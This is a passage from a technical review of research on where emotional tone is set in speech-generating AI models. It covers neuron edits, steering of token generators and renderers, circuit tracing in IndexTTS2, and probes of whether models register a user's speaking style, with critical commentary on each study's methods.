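- adding a constant $\alpha$ to each value
- clamping, which raises any value below $\alpha$ up to $\alpha$
- zeroing, which switches the neurons off.

Scaling with $\alpha = 1$, which doubles each value, was the main setting.

### What the edits did

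The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each judge detected the requested emotion, with emotion2vec first and Qwen3-Omni second. For example, when the model was asked for sadness, the column for matching neurons shows the effect of doubling its sadness neurons, and the next column shows the effect of doubling its neurons for anger, happiness or surprise.

| Edited part | Matching neurons | Another emotion's neurons | Random neurons | Word error rate, matching neurons |
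|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, language model | +4.27 / +3.60 | +0.34 / −0.05 | +0.52 / +0.01 | 19.0% to 29.7% |
| Kimi-Audio, language model | +1.19 / +7.65 | −0.19 / +0.96 | −0.76 / −0.12 | 2.8% to 4.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, language model | −0.20 / +0.40 | −0.08 / +0.09 | −0.05 / +0.14 | 3.0%, unchanged |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, synthesis module | +0.12 / −0.42 | +0.45 / −0.19 | +0.52 / +0.02 | 19.0% to 19.2% |

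Changing emotion-linked neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni's language model has a small but specific effect. Changing the matching neurons helped according to both judges, while changing random neurons or those for other emotions did almost nothing. Each average covers 6,000 outputs, so chance could plausibly explain a change of about 1 point but is unlikely to explain one of 4. Kimi-Audio also improved, though the two judges differ widely on how much. MiniCPM-o barely changed.

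Changed wording complicates the Qwen2.5-Omni result, as it did for Moshi. Zhao and colleagues didn't force the text, and doubling the emotion-linked neurons made the model depart further from the sentence it was supposed to repeat. If the model added sad words, either judge might have responded to them. Changing random neurons provides a partial check, since it raised the word error rate by 3.5 points without making the requested emotion more common. But random changes to the wording wouldn't favour sad words, so this check can't rule out that the judges responded to such words.

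Gentler scaling gives cleaner evidence. With $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5, the word error rate stayed within 2 points of its starting value, and emotion2vec detected the requested emotion 0.8 to 2.0 points more often. Tripling the values ($\alpha = 2$) raised that gain to 8.9 points when emotion2vec was the detector and 20.7 when Qwen3-Omni was. However, the word error rate reached 204%, or about two errors for every word in the original sentence, many of them extra words. With that many errors, the emotion scores are weak evidence about delivery.

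Zeroing the matching neurons made the requested emotion less common, which suggests that the model normally uses them to express it. Adding a constant or clamping was less reliable, visibly helping with sadness but not consistently across emotions.

Twenty listeners also compared 100 pairs of clips from Qwen2.5-Omni, one with the matching language-model neurons doubled and one without. When asked which clip better matched the requested emotion, they chose the edited one 62% of the time and the original 27%, and were undecided 11% of the time. They chose the edited clip most often for happiness (69%) and least often for anger (54%). This preference is much larger than the 4-point gain from the classifiers, but the two results are compatible because a voice can become noticeably sadder without a classifier changing its label from "neutral" to "sad". However, the listeners had no random-neuron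 clips to compare, and some pairs probably differed in their words.

For two speakers whose recordings were not used to choose the neurons, the effect stayed strong for anger and positive for surprise, but weakened for sadness and nearly disappeared for happiness.

### Where the neurons are

In all three language models, the selected neurons were mostly in the middle and later layers. They clustered in layers 11 to 15 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni and layers 19 to 22 of 28 in Kimi-Audio. Kimi-Audio also had a peak at layer 26 for happiness and anger. In MiniCPM-o, the neurons were more spread out, with more in the second half of its 36 layers than in the first.

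These are counts of neurons that passed the selection rule. Zhao and colleagues point out that the counts don't measure how strongly each layer affects the voice. They didn't test this by editing one group of layers at a time.

Which neurons are selected also depends heavily on how success is judged. When people instead of the classifier judged which conversions had succeeded, only about 21% of the selected neurons stayed the same, although their distribution over the layers was very similar. The new set worked nearly as well, with gains of 3.15 and 2.92 points and a smaller increase in word errors. So Qwen2.5-Omni probably has no single set of emotion neurons, and many different selections from the same layers can shift the voice.

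### What counted as the synthesis side?

Zhao and colleagues summarize the localization as if it covered all three models, but they report synthesis-side results only for Qwen2.5-Omni. They also don't specify which part of that model is the "speech synthesis module".

| Model | Edited as the language model | Tested as the synthesis side | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | MLPs in the Thinker's 28 layers | MLPs in the Talker, the renderer or both | Attention in every module |
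| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | MLPs in the backbone's 36 layers | No results reported | Speech-token generator, renderer, attention |
| Kimi-Audio | MLPs in 28 layers, probably the shared layers and the text branch | No results reported | Speech branch, renderer, attention |

Hugging Face lists three sub-models in the Qwen2.5-Omni code: the Thinker, the Talker and a renderer called token2wav. Zhao and colleagues' method fits the Talker better than the renderer, because it records gate values at each token position and the Talker generates one token at a time. But they call the parts they tested "late-stage synthesis modules" and contrast them with the language model, which works "before acoustic rendering". That sounds more like the renderer.

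If the edited neurons were in the renderer, a failure to change the emotion would be unsurprising, because the speech tokens leave the renderer little room to change the timing. It would also leave the Talker untested. If the neurons were in the Talker, the result is much more relevant to whether the backbone or the speech-token generator sets the tone.

The boundary in Kimi-Audio is also uncertain. vLLM's code for the model stores the main language model separately from the speech-only layers, which suggests that the 28 layers are the shared layers plus the text branch. The Kimi team doesn't specify where the branches divide. If they divide below layer 26, the happiness and anger neurons at that layer can affect the voice only by changing the words.

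### Does the failed edit point to the backbone?

In the synthesis module, none of the four selection rules produced a clear gain. Editing matching neurons produced changes of −0.87 to +0.32 points, as measured by emotion2vec, while editing random neurons produced a larger gain of 0.52 points. Zhao and colleagues call these edits "largely inert". That description fits the numbers, but there are several reasons why the synthesis module could still help set the emotion.

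Doubling the matching neurons in MiniCPM-o's backbone had just as little effect. It changed the scores by −0.20 and +0.40 points, compared with +0.12 and −0.42 in Qwen2.5-Omni's synthesis module. Zhao and colleagues suggest that MiniCPM-o responds less to this kind of intervention, and they don't conclude that its backbone has no control over emotion. The similar result for Qwen2.5-Omni's synthesis module shouldn't be taken to show that it has none either.

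MiniCPM-o's failure may be partly due to a lack of successful examples. If conversions succeeded as often on the 1,200 recordings used to choose neurons as on the test recordings, emotion2vec would have accepted only about 25 to 45 conversions each for anger, happiness and sadness, and about one for surprise. Zhao and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-Omni that 10 successes per emotion were too few to choose neurons reliably.

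A failed edit of a module's MLP neurons also doesn't show that the module lacks control over emotion. The Talker might use attention to pick up the tone from the Thinker's hidden states, or it might represent emotion across most of its neurons. Doubling 0.5% of the gate values could miss either mechanism. Zhao and colleagues don't report trying the other three edits or a range of strengths on the synthesis side.

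Using the same settings in both modules doesn't make the edits equally strong. In MiniCPM-o, for example, the backbone has about 442,000 MLP neurons and the speech-token generator about 61,000, so selecting 0.5% would give about 2,200 neurons in the backbone and 300 in the generator. Those 300 could have a larger or smaller effect than the 2,200, depending on what the neurons do. Nobody ran this test on MiniCPM-o's speech-token generator.

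Zhao and colleagues also cite the nearly constant word error rate as a sign that the synthesis edits did little. But they calculated it from the Thinker's text, which the Talker and the renderer can't change, so it would have stayed about the same however strong the edits were. Predicted naturalness is more informative because it depends on the audio. It changed by at most 0.04 on a five-point scale, so the edits may have been too weak to alter the sound much.

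The listening test covered only language-model edits. Listeners were better than the classifiers at noticing those edits, so they might have heard a difference in the synthesis clips too.

In parts of the paper, Zhao and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with emotion control being more accessible in the language model than in the modules they tested. In their conclusion, they go further and say the finding clarifies "where emotion control is actually mediated". The experiments support the first claim for Qwen2.5-Omni and this kind of edit, but they don't establish the second.

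### Instructed and spontaneous emotion

The task itself favors the backbone, because when a user asks for a sad voice, the backbone has to interpret the word "sad" before any other module can act on it. Strengthening its representation of "sad" might therefore make the voice sadder even if the backbone doesn't plan pitch or timing. In a cascade with style labels, for example, amplifying the right neurons in the language model could make it output the tag "cheerful" more reliably, but the synthesizer would still determine all the acoustic details.

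The selected neurons may well represent emotions in general. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, used the same margin rule to find neurons for recognizing emotion in recordings and photographs. Zeroing the neurons found with speech reduced Qwen2.5-Omni's recognition of the matching emotion in speech by 11.7 points, and zeroing those found with faces reduced its recognition in faces by 10.4 points. Zeroing neurons found with one kind of input also affected recognition in the other. These models answered with a letter and produced no speech, so neurons of this kind do more than plan a voice. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) had already reported such neurons for speech in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. Nobody has reported how many of these recognition neurons are also among those used for voice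 conversion.

The recognition study also shows that MiniCPM-o's backbone can respond to this kind of edit. Scaling the neurons for an emotion by half improved its recognition of that emotion in speech by 3.9 points, and zeroing them reduced it by 5.3 points. So its lack of response in voice conversion doesn't show that its neurons can't be steered.

With spontaneous emotion, nobody tells the model which emotion to express. If a user says that their dog has died, the model has to work out that a gentle voice would suit the reply. The voice-conversion study instead requested a specific emotion for every output, including those produced with another emotion's neurons. Its scores therefore measure whether an edit helped the model follow the request, not whether sadness neurons would make an ordinary reply sound sad.

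Following a request for an emotion and choosing a suitable tone unprompted seem to be separate skills. In the *Kimi-Audio Technical Report*, people rated five models from 1 to 5 on emotion control and on empathy in conversation. Kimi-Audio scored 4.27 for control and 3.39 for empathy, and GLM-4-Voice scored 3.77 and 3.07. All five models scored lower on empathy, but the rankings differed. OpenAI's GPT-4o was third for control (4.05) and first for empathy (3.87). Empathy ratings may partly reflect the words of a reply as well as its delivery. *OmniACBench* (2026), a benchmark of vocal control grounded in context, covers eight open models, including MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen3-Omni, and could be used to test how well models choose a tone without being asked.

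### What a matched test would need

Researchers could make a fairer comparison in Qwen2.5-Omni by editing the Thinker, the Talker and the renderer separately and reporting each result. They would force the text and transcribe the audio to check that the voice still says the right words. They would also have to match the strength of the edits, for instance by increasing each one until it causes the same small loss of intelligibility. They could then compare how much each edit changes the emotion.

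The Talker experiments also need a positive control. If scaling some of the Talker's neurons can make the voice faster or higher but no choice of neurons makes it sadder, that would be much stronger evidence that its neurons don't control emotion. Editing attention and whole hidden states as well as single neurons would cover the other places where the Talker might carry emotion.

Finally, the test should include conversations where nobody asks for an emotion. Researchers could use the forced-text comparison of sad and neutral conversations described earlier, then look for edits in each module that remove the difference between the two voices.

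## How much is decided after the speech tokens are chosen?

In text-to-speech models that choose speech tokens first and then render them as audio, the tokens seem to determine most of the difference in prosody between emotions. Edits inside the renderer can also change the emotion, but they tend to change whose voice it sounds like too. Only part of this evidence applies to dialogue models. GLM-4-Voice is the simplest dialogue model to test because one transformer produces both its text and its speech tokens, which leaves only the boundary between the tokens and the sound.

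### What GLM-4-Voice leaves to its renderer

Zeng and colleagues chose GLM-4-Voice's ratio of 13 text tokens to 26 speech tokens so that the text always stays ahead of the speech. The renderer starts after the first 10 speech tokens, which cover 0.8 seconds of audio.

The renderer follows the design of the text-to-speech system CosyVoice, in which a small network encodes the tokens for the flow-matching model. For each new block of audio, the renderer also receives the audio it has already generated. Zeng and colleagues describe no input that specifies which emotion to express.

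If a user asks for an angry voice and gets one, the anger must have reached the renderer through the tokens. Zeng and colleagues trained the transformer on dialogues with requested speeds, emotions and dialects. GLM-4-Voice did fairly well on emotion control in the Kimi team's comparison, so its tokens evidently carry some emotion. The renderer can still add a default style, learned from the one speaker it was tuned on, and random variation from the noise it starts with.

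Statistics gives a precise meaning to "how much is decided after the tokens". Let $Y$ be some feature of the voice, such as the pitch of the last word, and let $Z$ be the speech tokens. For a fixed text, the variance of $Y$ splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(E[Y \mid Z]) + E[\text{Var}(Y \mid Z)]$$

The first part is the variation between different token sequences, and the second is the average variation between renderings of the same tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pitch has a standard deviation of 30 Hz across many replies with the same words and 10 Hz across many renderings of the same tokens. The renderer then accounts for 100/900 of the variance, or about 11%.

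For Moshi and Qwen3-Omni the second part is zero, because their decoders always produce the same sound from the same sequence of codes. Mimi's weak reproduction of anger suggests that such a decoder can still limit the voice, though. Zeng and colleagues don't report the second part for GLM-4-Voice. It would be easy to measure by rendering the same tokens fifty times from different noise, but this measurement would miss the default style, which is the same in every rendering.

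### How much melody do the tokens keep?

The renderer has to supply whatever prosody the tokens leave out. Zeng and colleagues built their tokenizer into the speech recognizer Whisper and trained it to transcribe speech, including 700,000 hours with machine-made transcripts. Such training favors tokens that help identify words.

*LM-SPT* (2025) argues that this design may limit how expressive the speech can be, and Guo and colleagues say that training on recognition alone is not enough to preserve prosody. Chinese may be a partial exception because pitch distinguishes Chinese words, so keeping pitch information helps the tokenizer with the Chinese part of its training data.

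Most published tests of these tokens measure how well they preserve words and sound quality. When Zeng and colleagues rebuilt English recordings from them, the word error rate was 8.43%, compared with 8.36% for Mimi, which uses more than six times as many bits. GLM-4-Voice's tokens scored higher than Mimi's (3.39 to 2.89) on a measure that predicts naturalness without using the original recording, but lower (2.52 to 2.82) on one that compares the rebuilt speech with the original. *StableToken* (2025) also reported higher quality scores for GLM-4-Voice's tokens than for Mimi's, about 4.1 to 3.2.

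These scores suggest that the renderer fills in natural-sounding detail that differs from the original. But a renderer could turn a question into a statement and still sound natural with every word correct.

*Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) notes that studies have reached different conclusions about whether tokens of this general kind keep prosody. It attributes this to tests whose results depend on the training data and the decoder as well as the tokens.

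A more direct method is to rebuild speech from its tokens and compare its pitch contour with the original's. Huang, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) did this for several tokenizers in *Kanade*. At 12.5 tokens per second, tokens made by clustering a speech network's features gave a pitch correlation of 0.66 with the original. The Kanade tokenizer, which was trained to rebuild both those features and the spectrogram, reached 0.85 at the same rate. But the clustered tokens had a slightly lower word error rate (3.0% versus 3.3%).

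A tokenizer can therefore keep the melody at a low token rate, but we can't tell from word errors whether it has. Zeng and colleagues didn't train their tokenizer to rebuild sound, so I expect its tokens to lose more melody than Kanade's.

 The training method makes that likely, but it is no substitute for a measurement.

*Sequential Trajectories and Simultaneous Blending* (2026) tested how much emotion survives in CosyVoice 3's tokens, which are of a related kind. Emotional recordings rebuilt from these tokens had an average similarity of 0.944 to the originals, according to the emotion model emotion2vec+ large. This score is hard to interpret because speech with the wrong emotion scored anywhere from 0.44 to 0.90 on similar measures in the steering tests described below, depending on the dataset. If the decoder also received the original recording as a guide to the voice, some of the emotion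 could have come from that recording instead of the tokens.

### Giving the emotion to one stage at a time

CosyVoice2 and IndexTTS2 are text-to-speech models with the same token-then-render design as GLM-4-Voice. Neither has a backbone that works out a reply, so the user supplies the text and usually a reference recording with the desired emotion. Each has a 24-layer transformer that generates the speech tokens, followed by a flow-matching renderer and a vocoder.

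Both stages of CosyVoice2 take a reference, which allows the input swap from *CoCoEmo* described earlier, known as cross-conditioning. Write $x$ for the text, $c^e$ for an emotional reference and $c^n$ for a neutral one. Wang and colleagues produced two spectrograms:

$$m_{\text{generator}} = f_{\text{render}}(f_{\text{tokens}}(x, c^e),\, c^n) \qquad m_{\text{renderer}} = f_{\text{render}}(f_{\text{tokens}}(x, c^n),\, c^e)$$

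In the first, only the speech-token generator receives the emotion. In the second, only the renderer does.

For each of 300 samples, they made a neutral version and four emotional ones with the same script and speaker, then compared the pitch and loudness contours of all ten pairs. The comparison uses the concordance correlation coefficient. For contours $x$ and $y$ with means $\mu$, standard deviations $\sigma$ and ordinary correlation $\rho$, it is:

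$$CCC = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

Identical contours score 1. A low score means the emotions sound different from one another, which here suggests that the stage with the emotional reference has more influence.

| Measure | Emotion given to the generator | Emotion given to the renderer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of pitch contours | 0.109 | 0.305 |
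| Agreement of loudness contours | 0.308 | 0.737 |
| Spread of speaking rates | 0.691 | 0.518 |

On all three measures, the emotions differed more when the generator had the reference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the generator is the main source of emotional prosody and that the renderer mostly refines the details.

The direction of this result is convincing, but its size is uncertain because there is no baseline in which every run gets a neutral reference. Each token stands for a fixed length of sound, so the renderer can change the speaking rate only slightly. Yet the spread in speaking rate with an emotional renderer was 75% of the spread with an emotional generator. Much of the spread with the emotional renderer probably came from noise that a baseline would have revealed, such as new random draws of the tokens or errors in measuring the rate. The same noise could have lowered the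 agreement between contours in both columns.

The pitch score also mixes melody with overall level. If two contours have the same shape and a standard deviation of 20 Hz, but one is 40 Hz higher, their score is 800/2,400, or 0.33. A renderer that raised the pitch of a whole sentence could therefore score about 0.3 without changing the melody. Timing also affects the score. Wang and colleagues gave the contours a common length, but a pause in a different place would still misalign them and make the generator look more influential over pitch than it is.

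In this test, no listeners judged the emotion in the recordings. The test also had no run with an emotional reference at both stages, so it can't show whether the two stages reinforce each other.

### Steering the generator and the renderer

In *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models*, Wang, Bailey and Dang (2026) compared the hidden states of CosyVoice2's two stages. They trained probes to distinguish five emotions, then tested them on new recordings of speakers in the training data and on speakers who were not in it. Chance accuracy was 20%.

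| Stage | Best accuracy, familiar speakers | Best accuracy, new speakers | Average gap over all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-token generator | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Renderer | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The renderer's hidden states contain plenty of information about emotion, but much of it is tied to the speaker. A probe might learn what one person sounds like when angry and fail to recognize anger in another. In the generator, the same pattern for an emotion works for most speakers. Probe accuracy peaks in layers 10 to 17 of the generator and is roughly even across the renderer's layers.

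Wang, Bailey and Dang also estimated how many independent directions the hidden states vary in. Pooling the emotions raised this estimate by 0.84 in the generator and lowered it by 1.48 in the renderer. They take this to mean that the generator gives emotions more distinct directions, which should make them easier to blend. Like the probe results, these estimates describe the hidden states but don't show how the model uses them.

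The steering experiments test control directly. Their targets were blends of emotions, based on recordings that human raters disagreed about. If two raters heard happiness and one heard sadness, the target was two thirds happy and one third sad, and the steering direction was a weighted sum in the same proportions. The table gives the strongest setting the paper lists for each site. "Order" is the rank correlation between the intended emotions and the increases a classifier detected.

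| Recordings | Stage steered | Probability of target emotions | Order | Similarity to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | None | 0.065 | – | 0.871 |
| CREMA-D | Generator | 0.149 | 0.209 | 0.870 |
| CREMA-D | Renderer | 0.160 | 0.193 | 0.807 |
| CREMA-D | Both | 0.163 | 0.176 | 0.808 |
| IEMOCAP | None | 0.197 | – | 0.888 |
| IEMOCAP | Generator | 0.253 | 0.215 | 0.890 |
| IEMOCAP | Renderer | 0.272 | 0.117 | 0.844 |
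| IEMOCAP | Both | 0.274 | 0.170 | 0.845 |

Steering either stage raised the target emotions by a similar amount. Steering the renderer made the voice less like the original speaker's, while steering the generator hardly affected the similarity. Wang, Bailey and Dang attribute this difference to a vector identifying the speaker, which CosyVoice2's renderer receives and its generator doesn't. A change inside the renderer can therefore easily disturb the voice's identity.

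They also conclude, on weaker evidence, that the generator controls the proportions of a blend better on both datasets. Their table lists the renderer at strengths of 1 and 2, but the appendix to *CoCoEmo* has results for the same method at 1.5. At that strength, the renderer scored 0.216 for order and 0.257 for the target emotions on IEMOCAP, practically the same as the generator's 0.215 and 0.253. The renderer's speaker similarity was still lower, at 0.869, so the difference in speaker similarity is more dependable than the difference in blend control.

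The methods weren't matched either. For the generator, the researchers edited attention outputs in two layers. For the renderer, they edited 12 layers at each of the ten steps that turn noise into a spectrogram, using a technique from *EmoSteer-TTS* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2025). That technique uses emotion2vec to find the positions that matter most for an emotion. A classifier from the same family as emotion2vec later scored the results, which could have inflated the renderer's scores.

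Steering both stages at once added little, but the comparison is uneven because the joint runs used the same strength at both sites, up to 2.5, whereas steering the generator alone worked best at 5. At 2.5 the joint edits also began to damage the speech, and the word error rate on IEMOCAP reached 20.9%. The interaction between the two stages cannot be calculated without results for the generator alone at those lower strengths.

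Xie and colleagues had already changed the emotion of speech by steering flow-matching models, including F5-TTS and E2-TTS. Those two models generate a spectrogram from text without first choosing speech tokens, so the flow-matching model also determines the timing and melody. The results for these two models show what flow matching can control when no tokens constrain it. The CosyVoice2 results are the relevant ones for the renderer in a token-then-render design.

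Wang and colleagues also steered the generator when the requested emotion clashed with the words. On the sentences with the largest clash, the average probability of the requested emotion rose from 0.197 to 0.504 in CosyVoice2 and from 0.318 to 0.681 in IndexTTS2. The word error rate fell slightly in CosyVoice2 and rose from 5.1% to 6.6% in IndexTTS2. Broken speech is therefore less likely to explain these increases in emotion probability than it was to explain much of the steering in Moshi. The generator can evidently set a tone that the text doesn't suggest.

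### Following an emotion through IndexTTS2's generator

In *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit*, Du and colleagues traced how an emotional reference affects IndexTTS2's speech-token generator. They compared pairs of runs that used the same text and speaker but different references, one neutral and the other angry, happy or sad. IndexTTS2 converts the reference into an emotion vector and places that vector in a prefix, a block of positions before the text.

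In the first test, copying the prefix's hidden states at all 32 positions in the first layer from the emotional run into the neutral run moved the neutral run essentially the whole way to the emotional one. The reverse copy removed essentially the whole effect. These results were nearly guaranteed, because the runs differ only in their reference and the generator always picked the most likely token, so with the emotional prefix in place it should repeat the emotional run. A narrower copy is more informative, because four positions, 12 to 15, carried roughly half to two thirds of the effect.

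The generator has 480 attention heads, which move information between positions, and 24 MLP blocks. To find which of these pass the emotion on, Du and colleagues then used gradients to estimate how much each one contributed to an internal emotion score. The score measures how far the final layer's average hidden state has moved from neutral towards the target emotion. They selected components on eight pairs of runs, then tested the same selection on eight more.

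| Emotion | Components selected | Shift recovered | Recovered by random sets | Shift removed | Removed by random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 24 | 81% | 28% | 78% | 24% |
| Happiness | 23 | 88% | 42% | 86% | 46% |
| Sadness | 27 | 74% | 34% | 75% | 40% |

About 5% of the components account for 74 to 88% of the internal shift. But random sets of the same size and mix recovered 28 to 42% of it, so emotional information is also spread widely through the generator.

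Thirteen components appear in all three sets. Alone, they recover 79 to 86% of what the full sets recover. Swapping in their values from a different emotion weakened the target emotion in 47 of 48 cases, so they don't hold a single general signal for "emotional".

Part of the recovery may come from copying values late in the computation, as in the "Nobel Peace" example. Five or six of the components in each set are MLP blocks in the last six layers, right next to where Du and colleagues measure the score. To test this for anger, they left out the MLP blocks in the last four layers. Recovery fell from 82% to 70%, so those blocks matter but don't account for most of the result.

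The same edits changed the finished audio. Over 24 pairs per emotion, the anger edit raised the pitch by 2.8 semitones and the energy by 3.4 decibels. The happiness edit raised the pitch by 3.6 semitones and made the sound brighter. The sadness edit lowered the pitch by 1.0 semitone and the energy by 3.0 decibels. Changes inside the generator are therefore enough to alter the pitch and loudness of the speech. Scores from an emotion model were less consistent and showed no clear increase in anger. The only listener in the listening test was one of the researchers.

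The main analysis covers one speaker and one reference recording per emotion, so some of the components could respond to peculiarities of those recordings. Du and colleagues ran a partial check on another text-to-speech model, LLaSA-1B. Over 30 prompts, copying prefix states at its eighth layer recovered 86% of the shift towards anger in the generated speech tokens, while copying from a random position had almost no effect. They tested only anger and didn't look for individual components, so the check supports the route through the prefix but doesn't test the rest of the circuit.

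### What a sparse autoencoder adds

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 16 of the same generator. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list. Theirs used at most 32 of its 4,096 features at a time. They trained it on 56,000 generated recordings that combined 400 texts, seven emotions and 20 voices.

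For each emotion, they chose the six features that were active in many more emotional sentences than neutral ones. For anger, all six were active in every angry sentence and in none of the matching neutral ones. IndexTTS2 receives the emotion as an input, so the split might be this clean because the features simply register that input.

Steering the features also affects the voice. Strengthening one of them raised the average pitch by 23 Hz and increased the energy without significantly changing the duration. Twenty listeners rated how accurately the speech expressed the target emotion, on a scale from 0 to 5. Speech steered with the six chosen features scored 3.22, compared with 3.10 for an ordinary average-difference direction and 1.82 for six random features.

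For anger, an automatic similarity score was nearly the same for the chosen features and random ones (0.912 and 0.892), although listeners heard a large difference across the three emotions. This is another reason to be cautious about the 0.944 for CosyVoice 3's tokens.

Du and colleagues decided in advance to study the generator and didn't train an autoencoder on the renderer, so their study provides little evidence about which stage has more influence. They describe passing the generator's edited hidden states to the flow-matching renderer. If the renderer uses those states as well as the tokens, the generator can influence the sound without changing any tokens. An experimenter could measure this effect by editing the hidden states while holding the tokens fixed.

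### Why both stages can change the emotion

In the cross-conditioning test, each stage received the kind of reference it normally gets, and the emotional differences were larger when the generator had the reference. Steering shows how a stage can respond when an experimenter intervenes on it. CosyVoice2's renderer may add little emotion in normal use and still respond strongly to steering, like the playback control in the earlier example.

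The stages also control different features of the speech. When a model says "I'm sorry to hear that", the tokens largely fix how long "sorry" lasts and where the pauses fall. The renderer can still make the voice breathier, brighter or higher in pitch overall. Those qualities help express emotion, but they also help listeners recognize a speaker, which is consistent with the loss of speaker similarity when researchers steer the renderer.

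Steering the generator can also lower speaker similarity scores. In the autoencoder study, steering towards anger gave a score of 0.569, compared with 0.628 for random features. Du and colleagues caution that changes in pitch and energy can lower such scores even when the speaker still sounds like the same person. This could also affect the renderer results, although there the generator produced a similar gain in emotion without the drop in similarity.

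### What carries over to dialogue models

The renderer results should apply best to GLM-4-Voice, which uses the CosyVoice design. They suggest that such a renderer can express emotion from the tokens alone. GLM-4-Voice's renderer apparently gets no emotional reference, so it has less influence over the emotion than CosyVoice2's. However, its tokens carry 175 bits per second, compared with 325 for CosyVoice2's, so it probably has to fill in more of the sound. Without information about the conversation, it would fill the gaps with its speaker's usual delivery or with random variation. Sparse tokens would therefore probably make a sympathetic reply sound blander, rather than give it a different emotion that suits the conversation.

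Wang and colleagues call CosyVoice2's generator a language model, but it chooses speech tokens for a text it has been given, which is the Talker's job in Qwen2.5-Omni. These studies therefore don't show that a dialogue model's backbone decides the tone. If the same pattern holds in Qwen2.5-Omni, most of the emotional prosody is decided before the renderer starts, but it is still unclear how much of it the Thinker decides and how much the Talker does.

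The IndexTTS2 circuit has a similar limit. It starts with an emotion vector that the user's reference supplies, whereas a dialogue model has to infer from the conversation that someone whose dog has died would want a gentle voice. The heads and MLP blocks in the circuit are specific to IndexTTS2 and won't transfer, but the method could transfer if a forced-text comparison of two conversations replaced the comparison of two references.

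In GLM-4-Voice, rendering each resulting token sequence many times would also separate the emotion in the tokens from the random variation the renderer adds.

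## Does the backbone's perception of the user's mood reach the voice of the reply?

Models usually detect how the user sounds, but this often doesn't affect the wording of their replies. The few studies that score the voice of the reply suggest that it adapts to the user's mood only weakly, if at all. None traces a mood from the user's speech through to the model's, so they can't show which component fails.

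Unlike the neuron experiments, most of these studies leave the model to infer a suitable tone. Suppose a user says, "I took the dog in this morning." The words could describe a haircut or a last visit to the vet, and only a shaking voice suggests the vet. For the reply to sound gentle, the audio encoder has to capture the shaking voice, and the backbone has to represent it and use it to plan the reply. The plan can change the words, the delivery or both, but the delivery changes only if the audio module receives some information about the mood and uses it.

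### From the encoder to a description of the tone

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested the early links in three models: Qwen2-Audio, which answers only in text; Qwen2.5-Omni; and Chroma-4B, a dialogue model that can clone voices. They used recordings from the Expresso dataset, in which four people say the same sentences in seven styles, such as happy, sad, whispering and laughing. They trained each probe to identify the style using three speakers and tested it on the fourth. The probes couldn't rely on the words, because the sentences are the same in every style. They then asked the models to describe the tone of each recording.

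| Model | Best probe accuracy in the encoder | Probe accuracy at the last layer tested | Correct descriptions of the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82% | 79% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85% | 74% | 53.7% |
| Chroma-4B | 85% | 60% | 22.6% |

Guessing would be right 14% of the time. All three encoders clearly register the style, but the models lose it at different points.

A probe can still read the speaking style from Qwen2-Audio's last layer, but the model barely uses it. When "Go to hell!" was spoken in seven styles, its answer was anger or disgust for six of them. Qwen2.5-Omni loses more of the style information by its last layer but describes the tone much better, with 94% accuracy for whispering and 85% for laughing. A higher probe score at the last layer therefore doesn't mean that the model uses more of the information.

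Part of Qwen2.5-Omni's remaining gap comes from labels. It identified only 30% of the sad recordings, but in one example it called sad speech "sleepy", which suggests it detected the low energy. The probe had learned the seven labels from examples, while the model had to produce the right word on its own.

In Chroma, the accuracy of a probe for style falls from 85% in the encoder to 57% at the start of a later transformer, rises to 80% in the middle of that transformer, and falls again. Koduru and colleagues conclude that the style collapses before it reaches Chroma's language model. They didn't probe that language model, but relied on a similarity measure by which its hidden states were almost the same for every style. Similarity was also high, at 0.92 to 1.00, in the speech recognizer Whisper, where a probe still identified the style 83% of the time. The later recovery in Chroma is also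 hard to explain if the information was lost, since the words don't reveal the style. Either some of the information passed through the language model in a form that the measure didn't detect, or it reached the later transformer by another route.

To compare the influence of words and voice, Koduru and colleagues calculated a leakage ratio. Write $I_{\text{words}}$ for how closely the tone that the model reports depends on the words, and $I_{\text{style}}$ for how closely it depends on the speaking style. Both are normalized mutual information, which is 0 when two things are unrelated:

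$$L = \frac{I_{\text{words}}}{I_{\text{words}} + I_{\text{style}}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the reported tone depends mostly on the words. The ratio was 0.98 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.84 for Chroma and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The dataset has far more sentences than styles, which raises these ratios. When Koduru and colleagues grouped the sentences into seven clusters to match the seven styles, the ratios fell to 0.79, 0.32 and 0.02. The models stayed in the same order, but Chroma fell below 0.5, so whether it counts as driven mostly by words depends on whether the sentences are grouped.

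Koduru and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's better use of the voice to its training in speech generation. That may be right, but it is unclear from the Qwen team's report whether training the Talker changed the Thinker at all. The two Qwen models also differ in the layers that connect the encoder to the language model. Qwen2.5-Omni's advantage may also shrink when the words themselves suggest an emotion. In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, four models judged emotion mainly from the words when words and voice disagreed.

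### Can the represented tone change an answer?

Peng and Nuchged tested the next link, from the backbone's hidden states to its answer. They asked four models, including Qwen2.5-Omni, to classify recordings as questions or statements, or by emotion. Each model answered under three conditions: with only a transcript, with the audio, and with a transcript plus a written note about the tone. Their recovery measure shows how far the audio moved the model from the first result towards the last:

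$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{audio} - \text{transcript only}}{\text{transcript with note} - \text{transcript only}}$$

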